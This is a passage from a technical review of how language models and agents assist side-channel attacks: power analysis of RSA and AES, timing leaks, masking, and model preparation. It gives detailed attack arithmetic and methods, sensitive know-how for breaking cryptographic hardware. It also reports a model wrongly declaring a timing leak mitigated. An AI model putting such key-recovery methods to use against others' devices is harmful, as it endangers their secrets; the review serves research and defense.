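| RSA, 1,024-bit key | 1,535 | 43 | 1% | 65% |
| RSA, 2,048-bit key | about 3,072 | 86 | 0.01% | 42% |

These figures are optimistic because they use 0.9, the best rate on any real trace, for every target. They also apply only if someone has already cut the long trace between operations. At a rate of 0.2, the chance of getting 43 submissions right would be effectively zero.

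The figures are probably too low because they assume the pieces are independent. Pieces of one trace come from the same chip and have similar noise, so a method that works on one should often work on the next. If the model writes a program that separates squarings from multiplications, the attacker can run it on the other 42 pieces without asking the model again. In the best case, the success rate for the whole trace would then be close to the rate for a single piece. The true rate could be almost anywhere between 1% and 90%, and finding it would require trials on full-length traces.

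Repetition helps even if the submissions are independent. An attacker can check a complete RSA exponent without the device by encrypting a number with the public key and seeing whether the candidate exponent recovers it. The attacker could therefore repeat all 43 submissions until a candidate passes. An even chance of success would require about 64 rounds, or 2,752 submissions.

Voting takes far fewer submissions. If the attacker submits each piece three times and accepts the answer that appears at least twice, the success rate per piece rises from 90% to 97.2%, and the chance of recovering the whole key rises to about 29%. Five attempts per piece, with at least three matching answers required, raise that chance to about 69% and take 215 submissions in total. Voting helps only if the errors differ between attempts, so it can't correct an unusual segment that the model misreads the same way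 every time.

Wang and colleagues used error correction to recover the smart card's complete sequence of operations. Their program identified 99.6% of the 1,562 operations correctly, leaving about six errors. If errors were independent, a 36-operation piece at that accuracy would be entirely correct about 87% of the time, close to ChatGPT-4's best rate. The misread segments looked unusual and had received low rewards, so the researchers ranked all the operations by reward and reconsidered the lowest first. All the errors were among the 13 lowest, which left 2^13, or 8,192, combinations to try.

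Without this ranking, an attacker would have to consider about 2 × 10^16 ways to place six errors among 1,562 operations. An attacker who has the ranking can keep widening the search until a candidate passes the public-key check. A chatbot that returns only a list of operations doesn't provide this ranking, but disagreement between repeated attempts could show which operations are doubtful.

The public key can also correct errors in an unblinded exponent. The private exponent d, the public exponent e and the modulus N, which is the product of two secret primes p and q, satisfy

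e · d = 1 + k · (p − 1)(q − 1)

where k is a whole number smaller than e. The product (p − 1)(q − 1) differs from N only in about the lower half of its digits, so kN/e agrees with d in roughly the upper half. If e is 3 or 65,537, two common choices, the attacker can try every k and see which one matches the trace. He then knows about half of the exponent before relying on the model's answers, and can use that half to measure how often the model is wrong. The remaining 512 bits of a 1,024-bit exponent need about 22 submissions, and the chance of getting them all right at 0.9 each is 10%.

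Blinding makes this harder because the random multiple also changes the upper half of the private exponent. Fouque, Martinet and colleagues studied that case in *Power Attack on Small RSA Public Exponent*, where the public exponent is small and SPA reveals only scattered bits of the private exponent. An incomplete reading can therefore still be dangerous if the attacker knows which bits are reliable.

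### Preparing the trace

A simple filter, which Wang and colleagues used on their traces, replaces each reading with a weighted average:

new value = (w · previous new value + current reading) / (1 + w)

With w = 10, the current reading contributes one eleventh of the new value. A larger w removes more noise but also flattens the spikes that separate operations. In one trace, the noise and the spikes overlapped in frequency, so stronger filtering would have removed both. The researchers instead drew a smooth curve through the low points of the signal, which kept the boundaries between operations visible.

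Li, Liu and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT could do this work (*ChatGPT as Preprocessing Agents*, 2026, from a workshop held in June 2025). They wrote three prompt templates that described expert strategies in varying detail, and used them for six categories of preprocessing. They then examined the effect on SPA and CPA, using traces from several platforms and ciphers.

The abstract describes ChatGPT as effective in all six categories, but gives no success rates or baseline. Without a comparison to the same attack after an ordinary fixed filter, an improvement over raw traces might show only that filtering helps, which was already known. The templates also contained expert strategies, so the result is little evidence of how well ChatGPT would help someone who doesn't know that a trace needs cleaning.

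### Newer models

Both studies used models that are now old, and no published work appears to have tested a newer multimodal or code-running model on the same single-trace tasks. In *SCA-GPT*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on simple power analysis (SPA) with purpose-built tools, but their main success rates combine SPA with timing and differential power analysis. The agent that Gurram and colleagues describe attacked AES by differential power analysis, which is a different problem.

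For reading traces, better programming could matter more than better image recognition. A trace can contain a million samples or more, and a picture of the whole trace loses most of the detail that distinguishes one operation from the next. A model that can write and run code can analyze the samples directly, test several ways of dividing them into operations, and reject any result that contains two multiplications in a row. Newer models are far better at this kind of programming, so the 2024 success rates probably understate what they could do.

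Work on phones suggests that a language model can help with a side-channel attack without reading the signal itself. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, language models propose which iPhone system readings might reveal what the user is doing. Other software then converts each recording into features that change little if the signal shifts in time, and a pretrained model for tabular data classifies them using a few labeled examples. The system was 98.1% accurate at identifying which of 100 apps was open. The researchers excluded power measurements, which they said would need different noise models and feasibility checks.

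## Timing attacks and the judgement of small differences

A timing attack records only the duration of each operation. An agent can collect this data by running a program and reading a clock, without a probe or a trigger, and has no traces to align. It is harder to tell whether a small difference in duration depends on the secret or is only noise. In one of Waligóra's experiments, a language model had to make this judgement and probably got it wrong.

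### How a secret changes the running time

The simplest timing leak is an early exit. A program that checks a password may compare it with the stored one letter by letter and stop at the first mismatch. It therefore takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right. Someone who can measure the difference can find the first letter, then the second, and so on. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 26 · 8 = 208 guesses instead of 26^8, or about 209 billion.

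A secret-dependent branch has the same effect, as when the simple RSA program does an extra multiplication for each 1 bit. A program that runs the same instructions every time can still leak, because some instructions take longer for some values. Brumley (2026) gives an example in *SoK*: the multipliers in older 32-bit ARM chips took between two and five clock cycles, depending on how many leading bytes of an operand were zero. Division time also varies on many processors. On a processor with a cache (a small, fast memory for recently used data), a table lookup is quicker if the entry is already cached, so its duration can reveal which entry the program used.

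Code that avoids all these leaks is called constant-time. Zhang and Barthe, in *CT-LLVM*, define it as code with no secret-dependent data flow, control flow or variable-time operation. Its running time may still vary between runs, but not in a way that depends on the secret.

### Waligóra's password check

Waligóra asked the model to read a file containing a password check and run a timing attack on it, trying only the letters A to D in the first position. He then told it to fix the weakness and test again. A toolkit function returned these running times, in clock cycles:

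| First letter | Original check | Rewritten check |
|---|---|---|
| A | 224 | 1,708 |
| B | 224 | 1,708 |
| C | 224 | 1,708 |
| D | 268 | 1,704 |

The model correctly inferred from the original times that the password began with D. This was easy because the operator had named the attack and narrowed the choice to four letters.

The rewritten check takes more than six times as long, presumably because it always goes through a fixed number of letters. The 44-cycle difference is gone, but D still stands out because it is now four cycles faster. The model called the differences minimal, concluded that they revealed nothing useful about the secret, and declared the vulnerability mitigated. Waligóra, who has experience in the field, accepted this and describes the new check as time-invariant. Newer models still have difficulty with such verdicts. In *CESBench* (2026), a test of 11 language models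 on cryptographic engineering, justifying a security verdict was the weakest competence.

### Whether four cycles matter

An attacker can identify the right letter whether it is slower or faster than the others. A small microcontroller with no cache or operating system usually takes exactly the same number of cycles to run the same instructions on the same data. The three wrong letters gave identical times in both tests, which fits this. At 72 MHz, the highest speed of Waligóra's chip, four cycles last 56 nanoseconds. An inexpensive logic analyzer can resolve that if the chip signals its answer on a wire.

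The table still doesn't prove that the new check leaks. It has only one reading per letter, and a chance deviation in one of the four would fall on D one time in four. Waligóra shortened the transcripts for print, so the model may have taken more readings, but its reply doesn't mention any.

On a noisier target, an attacker can repeat each measurement and average the results. If single readings have a standard deviation of σ, the average of N independent readings has a standard deviation of σ/√N, so 100 readings reduce the noise tenfold. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ√(2/N). For a true difference of d cycles to equal five standard errors, the attacker needs

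N = 2 · (5σ / d)²

readings of each letter. The following table compares the two versions of the check.

| Noise in one reading (σ, in cycles) | Readings per letter, 44-cycle difference | Readings per letter, 4-cycle difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | about 310 |
| 100 | about 260 | about 31,000 |
| 1,000 | about 26,000 | about 3.1 million |

The rewrite made the timing difference 11 times smaller, so an attacker needs about 121 times as many readings. This helps the defender over a network, where delays can easily vary by more than 1,000 cycles, or 14 microseconds at 72 MHz. It helps very little on a chip with repeatable timing. Locking the device after ten wrong passwords would protect it much better in both cases.

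Averaging removes only random noise. If the agent takes all the readings for one letter first and the device then slows down, the averages will differ no matter how many readings there are. A proper test therefore mixes the inputs in random order. The tool dudect, as Brumley describes it, is a leakage test that compares running times for two classes of input. For the password check, one class would have the right first letter and the other a wrong one. A common statistic for the comparison is

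t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂)

where m is the average time in each class, s the standard deviation and N the number of readings. With 1,000 readings per class and a standard deviation of ten cycles, a four-cycle difference gives a t of about 8.9, which is far too large to be chance. The same test could miss a difference of less than about two cycles, so a negative result only sets a limit on the size of the leak. If the readings don't vary at all, the formula divides by zero, but then nobody needs it, because a difference that appears on every repetition is real.

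The tester should also change the password. If the new password starts with B and B becomes the fast letter, the running time depends on the secret. If D is still the fast letter, the cause is something about D itself and an attacker learns nothing from it. The model could already build and time programs, so it could have run this experiment, but it did not identify the need for it.

### From a password check to cryptographic code

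Timing attacks on cryptographic libraries are harder, partly because the source code may not show the leak. Brumley describes a flaw called Clangover in the reference code for ML-KEM, the standardized form of Kyber. The programmers had written a constant-time assignment, but the Clang compiler turned it into a branch on secret data. In a related flaw, KyberSlash, programmers had divided by a small public constant and expected the compiler to replace the division with faster operations, but some compilers left it in. An agent that only reads source code could miss both flaws, and so could one that uses a decompiler, because popular decompilers can optimize such leaks away.

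In *Constant-Time Code*, Pornin (2025) expects such failures to become more common and argues that constant-time coding is, or will soon be, infeasible in general.

Timing the compiled program avoids the problem of hidden branches but brings back noise. Brumley notes that dudect may need millions of measurements to detect a subtle leak and can't show which line of code caused it. Other tools mark the secret data and follow it through the compiled program, which locates the leak but doesn't measure the time difference.

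Even experts disagree about small timing differences. A flaw in the widely used OpenSSL library reveals part of the one-time secret behind each signature on PowerPC processors. The timings for different secrets overlap heavily, even when measured on the same machine, and nobody has made clear how an attacker could separate them. MITRE gave the flaw an official vulnerability number, which OpenSSL disputed. Another attack, LadderLeak, gains less than one bit per signature and needs about 8.6 billion (2^33) signatures. If an agent reported every statistically significant difference, many of its reports would not describe a practical attack.

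### Language models that look for timing leaks

The clearest recent case is a flaw in RustCrypto, a collection of Rust cryptographic libraries. Its code for ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, divided values derived from the private key. According to the RustSec advisory, an analyzer that searches compiled code for variable-time instructions found the division. The developers replaced it with Barrett reduction, which uses multiplication instead.

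The advisory doesn't mention a language model, but *Trophy case*, by the security company Trail of Bits, credits the discovery to a package of instructions and tools that the company wrote for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to the company's *Constant-Time Analysis*, software compiles the code and flags every suspicious instruction, and the agent or its user then decides which of them handle secrets. Trail of Bits calls this second step "the work", because a division by a variable is harmless if both numbers are public. Nobody appears to have published a false-positive rate, so it is unclear how many harmless instructions the agent reports for each real leak.

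The evidence for this flaw is the instruction itself. The advisory rates the severity at 6.4 out of 10 and says an attacker with precise measurements could learn about the key, but it reports no timings from real hardware and no recovered key. According to the copy of the instructions in skills.sh's *Constant-Time Analysis*, a separate package measures running programs.

In a second case, the security company AISLE says its AI system found a timing leak in OpenSSL's code for SM2, an elliptic-curve signature scheme, on 64-bit ARM processors. The leak had been there for about two years. NVD's *CVE-2025-9231 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that measurements showed a timing signal, but adds that the reporter didn't try to recover a key over a network. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9231* rates the flaw as moderate because an attack would need very precise timing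 and a specialized setup. OpenSSL also doesn't directly support SM2 certificates in ordinary secure web connections. The claim that an AI system found the leak is AISLE's own, and it doesn't establish how much of the work a language model did.

In both cases, AI tools helped find places where a library might leak. Recovering a key from such a leak is a separate task, and nobody appears to have published a key recovery using either flaw.

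Work on phones offers one way to reduce false positives. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, a language model proposes channels, and software compares each one with the system's documentation, checks whether an ordinary app could take the measurement, and then tests whether the readings really differ between events. The software also sends the model a summary of the rejected ideas. Cryptographic code would need different checks, but requiring a measured difference before accepting a claim would work there too.

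### Repairing leaks and writing constant-time code

*ZeroLeak* (Tol and Sunar, 2023) showed early on that a language model can repair leaks if another program finds them. The system ran the code through Microwalk, a tool that records branches and memory accesses for many different secrets and checks whether they are statistically related to the secrets. It then gave the model the leaking line and the reason for the leak, and repeated the process until Microwalk found no more leaks. GPT-4 fixed 97% of the 33 leaks in a set of small C programs, at a total cost of $1.34, while GPT-3.5 fixed 62%.

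A vague request was much less useful. Tol and Sunar warn that a model told only to "make the code constant-time" may apply the phrase's other meaning in computer science, a running time that doesn't grow with the size of the input. They also found that models did poorly at fixing a complex program in one attempt.

Microwalk would probably have helped with the password check. If the remaining four cycles came from a branch that depends on the password, the tool would have reported the branch, and the model wouldn't have had to judge whether four cycles were too few to matter. But Microwalk doesn't time the program on the target chip. If a division always runs at the same point, Microwalk's records look the same however long the division takes, so a loop built on Microwalk alone could pass code with the flaw found in RustCrypto.

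Ordinary software tests don't catch such mistakes either. *CT-KAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that known-answer tests, which compare a cipher's output with published results, don't measure timing. An agent that keeps editing until these tests pass can therefore produce code that gives correct output but leaks information through its timing. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) describes a workflow whose prompt requires the agent to enforce constant-time execution when it designs hardware for post-quantum cryptography. Only a test of the finished design can show that the agent met this requirement.

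Models have also had trouble with more basic requirements. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) reports that only 23.3% of 240 samples from three models compiled, mostly because the models called functions that don't exist or misused Rust's type system. An agent with a compiler can correct many of these errors, as Waligóra's model did in C. *CIPHER* (2026) reports that seven models produced vulnerable cryptographic code at high rates, and that explicitly asking for secure code helped only modestly.

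Agents could still help by running tests that people skip. Tol and Sunar cite a survey in which 61.4% of cryptographic library developers either didn't know about tools for checking constant-time code or didn't use them. Zhang and Barthe attribute the low use to the tools being hard to run and maintain. Coding agents can often set up such a tool, write the small program it needs and read its report, and none of these tasks requires guessing how many cycles are safe to ignore.

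## Attacks on protected implementations and hardware ciphers

Constant-time code can still leak secrets through its power draw, because the chip handles secret data even when every operation takes the same time. Designers therefore use masking and shuffling against power analysis, and many chips now run AES in a dedicated circuit instead of software. In 2026, an expert and a language model improved a published attack on masked and shuffled AES, and an academic group reported that an agent had overcome the noise in an AES circuit.

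### How masking hides a bit

Take a single secret bit s. A masked program draws a fresh random bit m for each encryption and computes with s ⊕ m instead of s. Suppose that the chip handles m at one moment and s ⊕ m at another, and that the power reading at each moment equals the bit plus some noise. Leaving out the noise, there are four cases:

| Secret bit s | Mask m | Masked bit s ⊕ m | Product after subtracting ½ from each reading |
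|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +¼ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +¼ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −¼ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −¼ |

Each reading averages one half whether s is 0 or 1. A first-order attack, which examines each point in time separately, therefore finds no correlation with the secret, however many traces it uses.

But the two readings match when s is 0 and differ when s is 1. A second-order attack subtracts the average from each reading and multiplies the results. The product averages +¼ when s is 0 and −¼ when s is 1, so the correlation with s returns.

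The attack needs many more traces because multiplying the two readings combines their noise. If each reading has a correlation of r with its own bit, the product has a correlation of r² with the secret. At r = 0.1, this raises the standard estimate of the traces needed from about 2,750 to about 277,000.

A whole byte is even harder to attack because the product of two Hamming weights also pairs bits from different positions, such as the third bit of the mask with the fifth bit of the masked value. These pairs contain no information about the secret, and they limit the correlation to 1/√8, or about 0.35, even without noise.

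The attacker also has to know which two points in the trace to combine. A trace of 1,000 samples has about 500,000 pairs, and testing them all makes it much more likely that a wrong guess will score well by chance.

### What shuffling adds

In each round, AES can apply the S-box to the 16 bytes in any order. A shuffled program picks a new random order for every encryption, so a given byte appears at a given position in only one trace out of 16. The correlation at that position falls to a sixteenth, and the number of traces needed rises 256-fold.

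An attacker can reduce this penalty by averaging the signal over all 16 positions. Every trace then contains the target byte, plus 15 others that act as noise. Independent contributions add up as the square root of their number, so the correlation falls only to a quarter, and the attack needs 16 times as many traces instead of 256.

The following estimates assume a correlation of 0.52 at each leaking moment, the value that Waligóra measured for unprotected mbedTLS.

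| Protection and attack | Correlation | Traces, by the standard estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary CPA | 0.52 | 86 |
| Masking, two moments combined | 0.096 | about 3,000 |
| Masking and shuffling, one position | 0.006 | about 775,000 |
| Masking and shuffling, 16 positions averaged | 0.024 | about 48,000 |

Measurements on a real chip follow the same pattern. In *Spatial Dependency Analysis to Extract Information from Side-Channel Mixtures*, Vasselle, Thiebeauld and Maurine (2021) used electromagnetic traces to attack masked and shuffled AES on an STM32F446 microcontroller. Their best version of CPA averaged the 16 positions and recovered the key with 47,000 traces. This result is close to the estimate partly by luck, since the 0.52 comes from another chip and another kind of measurement.

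The security company eShard, where two of the three researchers worked, later released a set of these measurements as an open challenge. Vasselle (2023) announced it in *Masked and Shuffled Dataset for Side-channel Researchers*. In the second part of that article, Vasselle reports that second-order CPA without averaging found no key byte in 100,000 traces. With averaging, it recovered most of the key from about 60,000 traces, but the correct value of one byte was still not ranked first at 100,000.

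To average the 16 positions, the attacker must know exactly where they are. Vasselle and his colleagues found them using the key and the masks, which no real attacker has. They leave finding the positions without that knowledge as an exercise for the reader.

### The 2021 attack

Vasselle and colleagues found a way to avoid locating each operation. It builds on Scatter, which ignores the order of the readings within a chosen part of the trace and records only how often each value occurs. Shuffling the order of the S-box operations does not change these counts.

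Because of the masking, the attack needs readings from two parts of the trace, one where the chip handles the mask and one that contains all 16 S-box operations. It pairs every reading from one part with every reading from the other and counts the pairs on a grid. For each key guess, the attacker sorts the traces into nine groups by predicted Hamming weight, from 0 to 8, and compares each group's grid with the grid for all traces. The right guess produces connected patches where pairs are unusually common or rare, while a wrong guess produces mostly scattered specks.

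Earlier versions of Scatter added up the differences across the whole map, which ignored how they were arranged. Vasselle and colleagues instead scored each map by Moran's index, a statistic geographers use to measure clustering. It is close to 1 when high and low values form large patches and close to 0 when they are scattered at random. This change reduced the number of traces from 42,000 to 15,000.

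After 4,000 traces, the correct key was already among roughly the 2^32 most likely candidates. An attacker with one message and its encryption could test that many on an ordinary computer. The analysis therefore needs all 15,000 traces only to find the key without such a search.

The attack doesn't need the exact position of each operation, but the researchers used the known masks to prepare the traces. They located the leaks with shuffling switched off, cut out the relevant parts and joined them together. An attacker starting with a recording of the whole encryption would first have to find those parts.

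Neural networks can also find useful features without a reference device, but Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that existing methods mostly require knowing the cipher's non-linear step in advance, which limits their use on undisclosed designs.

### Half a day with a language model

In May 2026, Gagnerot used a language model in eShard's analysis platform to reproduce this attack from the public paper and traces. The model wrote a working Python version within an hour. About an hour later, Gagnerot had an improved version that needed fewer traces. A mostly automatic overnight session tested six other ways of building the maps, and all did worse. The work took about half a day of his attention and about 24 hours of running time for the model and its programs.

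The improvement filters the readings with a wavelet, a short wave pattern, before counting them. The filter responds strongly to changes in the signal at about the same speed as the pulses from the S-box operations, and weakly to slow drift in the power supply and to the chip's clock. The program then drops the sign of the response, because the leak can push the signal either way. The patches on the map should stand out sooner with less unrelated variation in the readings.

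| Method | Traces, Vasselle and colleagues | Traces, Gagnerot |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter, differences added up | 42,000 | 50,000 |
| The same, with wavelet filter | | 20,000 |
| Scatter with Moran's index | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| The same, with wavelet filter | | 10,000 to 15,000 |

Gagnerot describes the last result as a 33% reduction, from 15,000 traces to 10,000, but his figures are inconsistent about whether 10,000 are enough. His results table shows complete recovery in all ten trials with 16 map divisions along each axis, and a range of 10,000 to 15,000 traces with 32. His summary reports success in only 80% of trials at 10,000 traces. The 80% may refer to the 32-division map, but he doesn't specify.

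Ten trials are too few to be conclusive. The 95% confidence interval for eight successes in ten is 44% to 97%, and for ten in ten it is 69% to 100%. The trials also used the same set of recordings from one device, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would work on another chip. The filter probably reduces the number of traces needed, by up to a third.

The comparison with the earlier work is also less favorable to the new method than Gagnerot suggests. In the 2021 paper, Vasselle and colleagues describe their results on ASCAD, another public set of traces, as the best of ten attempts. Gagnerot applies that description to their 15,000-trace result on the masked and shuffled chip. His own replication succeeded with 15,000 traces in all ten trials, so the original result doesn't seem to have been lucky. He also claims that the filter improved the simpler version of Scatter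 by a factor of 2.5, but he calculates this from 50,000 traces. The 2021 paper reports 42,000, which gives a factor of 2.1.

Needing fewer traces would help a real attacker little on a chip like this one, because Waligóra's equipment can record 5,000 traces in about four minutes. It would matter more on a product that limits how often it uses a key, or where each measurement is slow.

Other claims in the article needed closer checking. Gagnerot reports that a simpler formula for comparing maps gave scores "bit-for-bit identical" to the original's. The two formulas give different values for nearly every input, so one would expect similar scores rather than identical ones. He attributes the match to the averaging in Moran's index, but a programming mistake that ran the same formula twice would also produce identical scores. He also says one method kept working in a simulation with heavy noise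 where everything else failed. His table lists its margin as 0.44 standard deviations, against 0.31 for another method, and neither would identify a key with any confidence.

Gagnerot is also an unusual user. He works for the company that sells the platform, and the references in the 2021 paper list him as a co-author of the 2018 paper that introduced Scatter. He says he had done little side-channel analysis in recent years, but he could still recognize a promising result and direct the next step. He writes that "I" tried different kinds of preprocessing, so it is unclear whether he or the model suggested the wavelet. He doesn't name the model, and he didn't try the same work without one.

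The experiment was a known-key test. The public traces come with the key and the masks, and the parts of the trace to analyze were already known. Gagnerot chose the filter and the map size by how well they worked on those traces. Testing the final version on ASCAD, where the 2021 paper provides results for comparison, would have shown whether the improvement carries over to another target.

In this experiment, a language model helped an expert turn a difficult paper into working code in an hour and let him test many variations while he did something else. Implementing such a paper can take much longer, and Gagnerot notes that people had considered Scatter too complex to run compared with CPA. But the most specialized parts of the original attack, measuring the chip and finding where the masked values leak, were already done, so the experiment does not show that AI can break protected AES.

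### Why a circuit leaks differently from a program

When a microcontroller runs AES in software, each S-box output travels over shared wires, so the power draw often follows the output's Hamming weight. In a dedicated AES circuit, the S-box output usually goes straight into the next piece of logic, and the circuit may store only the result of each round in a register.

Writing to a register uses power mainly when bits change, so the attacker must predict the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ between the old and new contents. Writing 6A to a register flips two bits if the register held 2B and all eight if it held 95. In the formula from Brier and colleagues, the reference word R is therefore the previous state of the cipher.

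Attackers often choose the last round because it has no mixing step and its output is the ciphertext, which they may be able to see. With one ciphertext byte and a guess at one key byte, they can work backward through the S-box to a byte of the previous state.

*Breaking Hardware AES on the MSPM0G3507*, by bedri-zija, applies this idea to the AES circuit in a Texas Instruments microcontroller. The circuit takes 168 clock cycles per encryption. The attack recovered the whole key from 45,500 traces, whereas Waligóra recorded 200 traces for the first key byte of a software cipher. This was another known-key test, using the sample key from the AES standard.

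Before the attack, bedri-zija used the known key to find where each round leaks. This step correlated the traces with the Hamming weight of the S-box output, the model used for software, and found peaks of about 0.05 to 0.06 in all ten rounds. The software model therefore captured some of this circuit's leakage. At a correlation of 0.05, the standard estimate is that an attack needs about 11,000 traces, but bedri-zija doesn't report a key-recovery attack with that model.

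The prediction that did recover the key doesn't quite match the explanation given for it. It counts the bits that differ between the input and output of one S-box. But the last round also moves 12 of the 16 bytes to new positions, so each of those bytes replaces an unrelated one in the register. bedri-zija says that moving bytes doesn't affect the distance, which is true of the distance between a byte's values before and after the S-box, but not of the distance between a byte and the one it replaces in the register.

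If the leak came only from writing the final result to the register, the prediction should have failed for those 12 bytes. It worked for all 16, so much of the signal probably came from the S-box logic, or from a register that the circuit updates before moving the bytes. An attacker who can check a key by encryption doesn't need to know which explanation is right. An agent with the same check could automatically try many leakage models and keep whichever produces a valid key.

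### An agent and a fully unrolled circuit

Gurram and colleagues had their agent measure a fully unrolled AES circuit with 161,000 logic gates. It has no register between rounds for the attacker to target, and the activity of all the rounds overlaps.

A low sampling rate can make this worse. *Backing the Wrong Horse* (2025) describes measurements of a simpler AES circuit on the same training board, the CW305. The circuit ran at 10 MHz and the recorder took 40 million samples per second, or four per clock cycle. If an unrolled circuit completes all ten rounds in one cycle, four samples are too few to separate them.

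Ten rounds with 16 S-boxes each give 160 S-boxes. If all of them contribute equally and independently to the power draw, a perfect prediction of one S-box's contribution has a correlation of 1/√160, or about 0.08, with the total. With only one round active, the correlation is 1/√16, or 0.25. Real circuits are less regular, but the reported rise from about 0.11 to above 0.318 is roughly what one would expect from removing the activity of the other nine rounds.

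If 0.11 is the true correlation for the right key byte, ordinary CPA would also have worked. By the standard estimate, it would have needed about 2,270 traces, which Waligóra's equipment could record in about two minutes. At a correlation of 0.318 the estimate is 258, so the new method would have reduced the number of traces needed by a factor of almost nine.

Whether the correlation of 0.11 was a real signal depends on the number of traces, which is not stated. With 5,000 traces, noise alone would almost never produce a correlation that high. With 1,500, the highest value among many guesses and samples could easily reach 0.11 by chance, but 0.318 would be far too large to be noise. With only 200 traces and a long recording, even 0.318 could be noise. It may therefore be right to call 0.11 statistically insignificant, but the agent may simply have collected too few traces to detect a real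 signal.

It is also unclear how the agent's baseline subtraction works. Subtracting the same trace from every recording cannot change a correlation, because the formula already subtracts the average. So either the baseline varied between recordings or the agent also changed something else. "Zero-State" in the method's name may mean that the circuit started each measurement from an all-zero state. This would make the reference word R known and the predictions more accurate, but the paper's abstract doesn't confirm it.

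The abstract doesn't describe the agent's prompts or toolkit either, so it is unclear whether the agent came up with the idea or chose it from options that people supplied.

The abstract reports no blind key recovery. The agent made its 16 maps of the circuit's wiring using the cipher's internal state, which a real attacker would not have, but the maps could help a designer find which parts leak.

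The abstract does not explain the word "masked" in the paper's title. It mentions no random masks, only that the design software had rearranged the circuit in ways that obscured individual bits. "Masked" may refer to this rearrangement, but true masking combines secret values with fresh random data. A correct first-order masking scheme would leave no correlation between the power draw at any single moment and a prediction based on the unmasked value. The abstract describes no second-order attack, so correlation peaks above 0.318 for every byte would suggest that the circuit was unmasked, that its masking was faulty, or that the analysis used the masks.

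Gurram and colleagues conclude that unrolled circuits are not a robust defense against adaptive, autonomous analysis. If the correlation of 0.11 was real, the circuit was already vulnerable to a person using ordinary CPA and a few thousand traces.

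## Giving the model expert knowledge in advance

A general language model's training data includes material on side-channel analysis, but the model may not apply the right fact at the right moment, and it has no software of its own for handling traces. In the experiments described so far, people addressed these gaps one task at a time. Waligóra wrote functions for his models to call, and Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) put expert advice into each prompt. Researchers have also prepared models for the whole field by training them further on specialist texts, giving them documents to search, and connecting them to finished analysis tools.

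### Further training

*AgentSCA*, a 2023 master's thesis by Yaman, compared prompting with two kinds of further training. The first was fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller, specialized set of texts. Yaman collected lecture notes, books and papers, used a language model to turn them into questions and answers, and trained a model on these through OpenAI's service. For the second, he rated the fine-tuned model's work on each task from 1 to 5 and used reinforcement learning to make highly rated answers more likely.

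| Preparation | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| A prompt that lists the steps of the analysis | 6 |
| Fine-tuning | 8 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 9 |
| Fine-tuning, then human ratings | 10 |

The scores come from ten short-answer questions, not from attacks. One question is what threshold the usual leakage test uses (4.5), and another is what to do if that test shows a strong leak but the correlations stay low (change the leakage model). Yaman prepared 15 tasks, but the scores cover only these ten. He also doesn't describe a separate set of questions for the final test, so the last model may have trained on ratings of its answers to the same questions.

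Fine-tuning also led the model to get the threshold wrong, although the unprepared model had answered that question correctly. Yaman reports that the fine-tuned model had overfitted, meaning it had learned its training examples too closely and gave similar answers in different situations.

The coding results depended heavily on what the operator supplied. Without preparing the model, Yaman asked it to attack the step where AES XORs the key with the message, and it wrote code that attacked the S-box output instead. Yaman counts this as a failure, though the S-box output is usually the better target. More seriously, the code tested only one key guess, so it could not rank the alternatives. The model succeeded after Yaman showed it a worked example, but the example was a program for the same attack.

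For the AES experiment, Yaman measured electromagnetic emissions from a training board. He reports that code from the final model recovered the key with fewer than 2,000 traces. The printed code predicts by counting nonzero elements. Given a byte as an ordinary number, it would return 1 for every nonzero value instead of the Hamming weight. The code is right only if another function, missing from the listing, first splits the byte into bits.

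The other target was Google's Edge TPU, a chip that runs neural networks. The secret was the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Yaman removed the chip's cover and scanned its surface with a probe. Leakage tests on 3,000 traces gave scores between 20 and 60, far above the threshold of 4.5, and the number of peaks matched the network's 22 layers. But when he tried to recover a single weight, wrong guesses scored as well as the right one.

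Yaman attributes this to multiplication being non-linear. A more specific reason is that his leakage model predicts the number of 1 bits in the product of a known input and a guessed weight, and doubling a binary number only adds a 0 at the end, which leaves that number unchanged. With an input of 5, a weight of 3 gives 15 (1111 in binary) and a weight of 6 gives 30 (11110), both with four 1 bits. Under this model, the weights 3, 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 and 192 always lead to the same predictions, so recording more traces can't separate them.

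The thesis lists successful attacks on both targets among its contributions, but according to its discussion chapter, the system cannot attack the Edge TPU. The chapter describes the leakage models generated for that chip as promising but not yet fully functional.

### Searching a library during the task

Unlike further training, retrieval leaves the model unchanged and keeps the knowledge in a collection of documents. When the agent needs a fact, a search program finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. People can correct or extend the collection without retraining the model.

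SCA-GPT, which Zhou and colleagues revised in September 2026, combines retrieval with a set of analysis tools. Its library draws on 155 documents. The researchers tested the search separately and reported that the first five passages returned included a correct one for 89.7% of questions (Hit Rate@5). They also reported a mean reciprocal rank (MRR@5) of 74.1%. This measure averages a score across the questions, where a question scores 1 if the first correct passage is at the top, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, with 0 if none of the five is correct.

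An invented set of five questions shows the difference:

| Question | Position of the first correct passage | Hit | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many traces does the test need? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Which threshold applies? | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Which inputs should stay fixed? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| When may the tester align the traces? | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Which clause covers timing? | Not in the first five | 0 | 0 |
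| Average | | 80% | 55% |

The two published figures imply that the top passage was correct for between about 58% and 70% of questions. The low end assumes that all the remaining hits ranked second, and the high end that they all ranked fifth. For roughly one question in ten, the search returned nothing useful among the first five passages.

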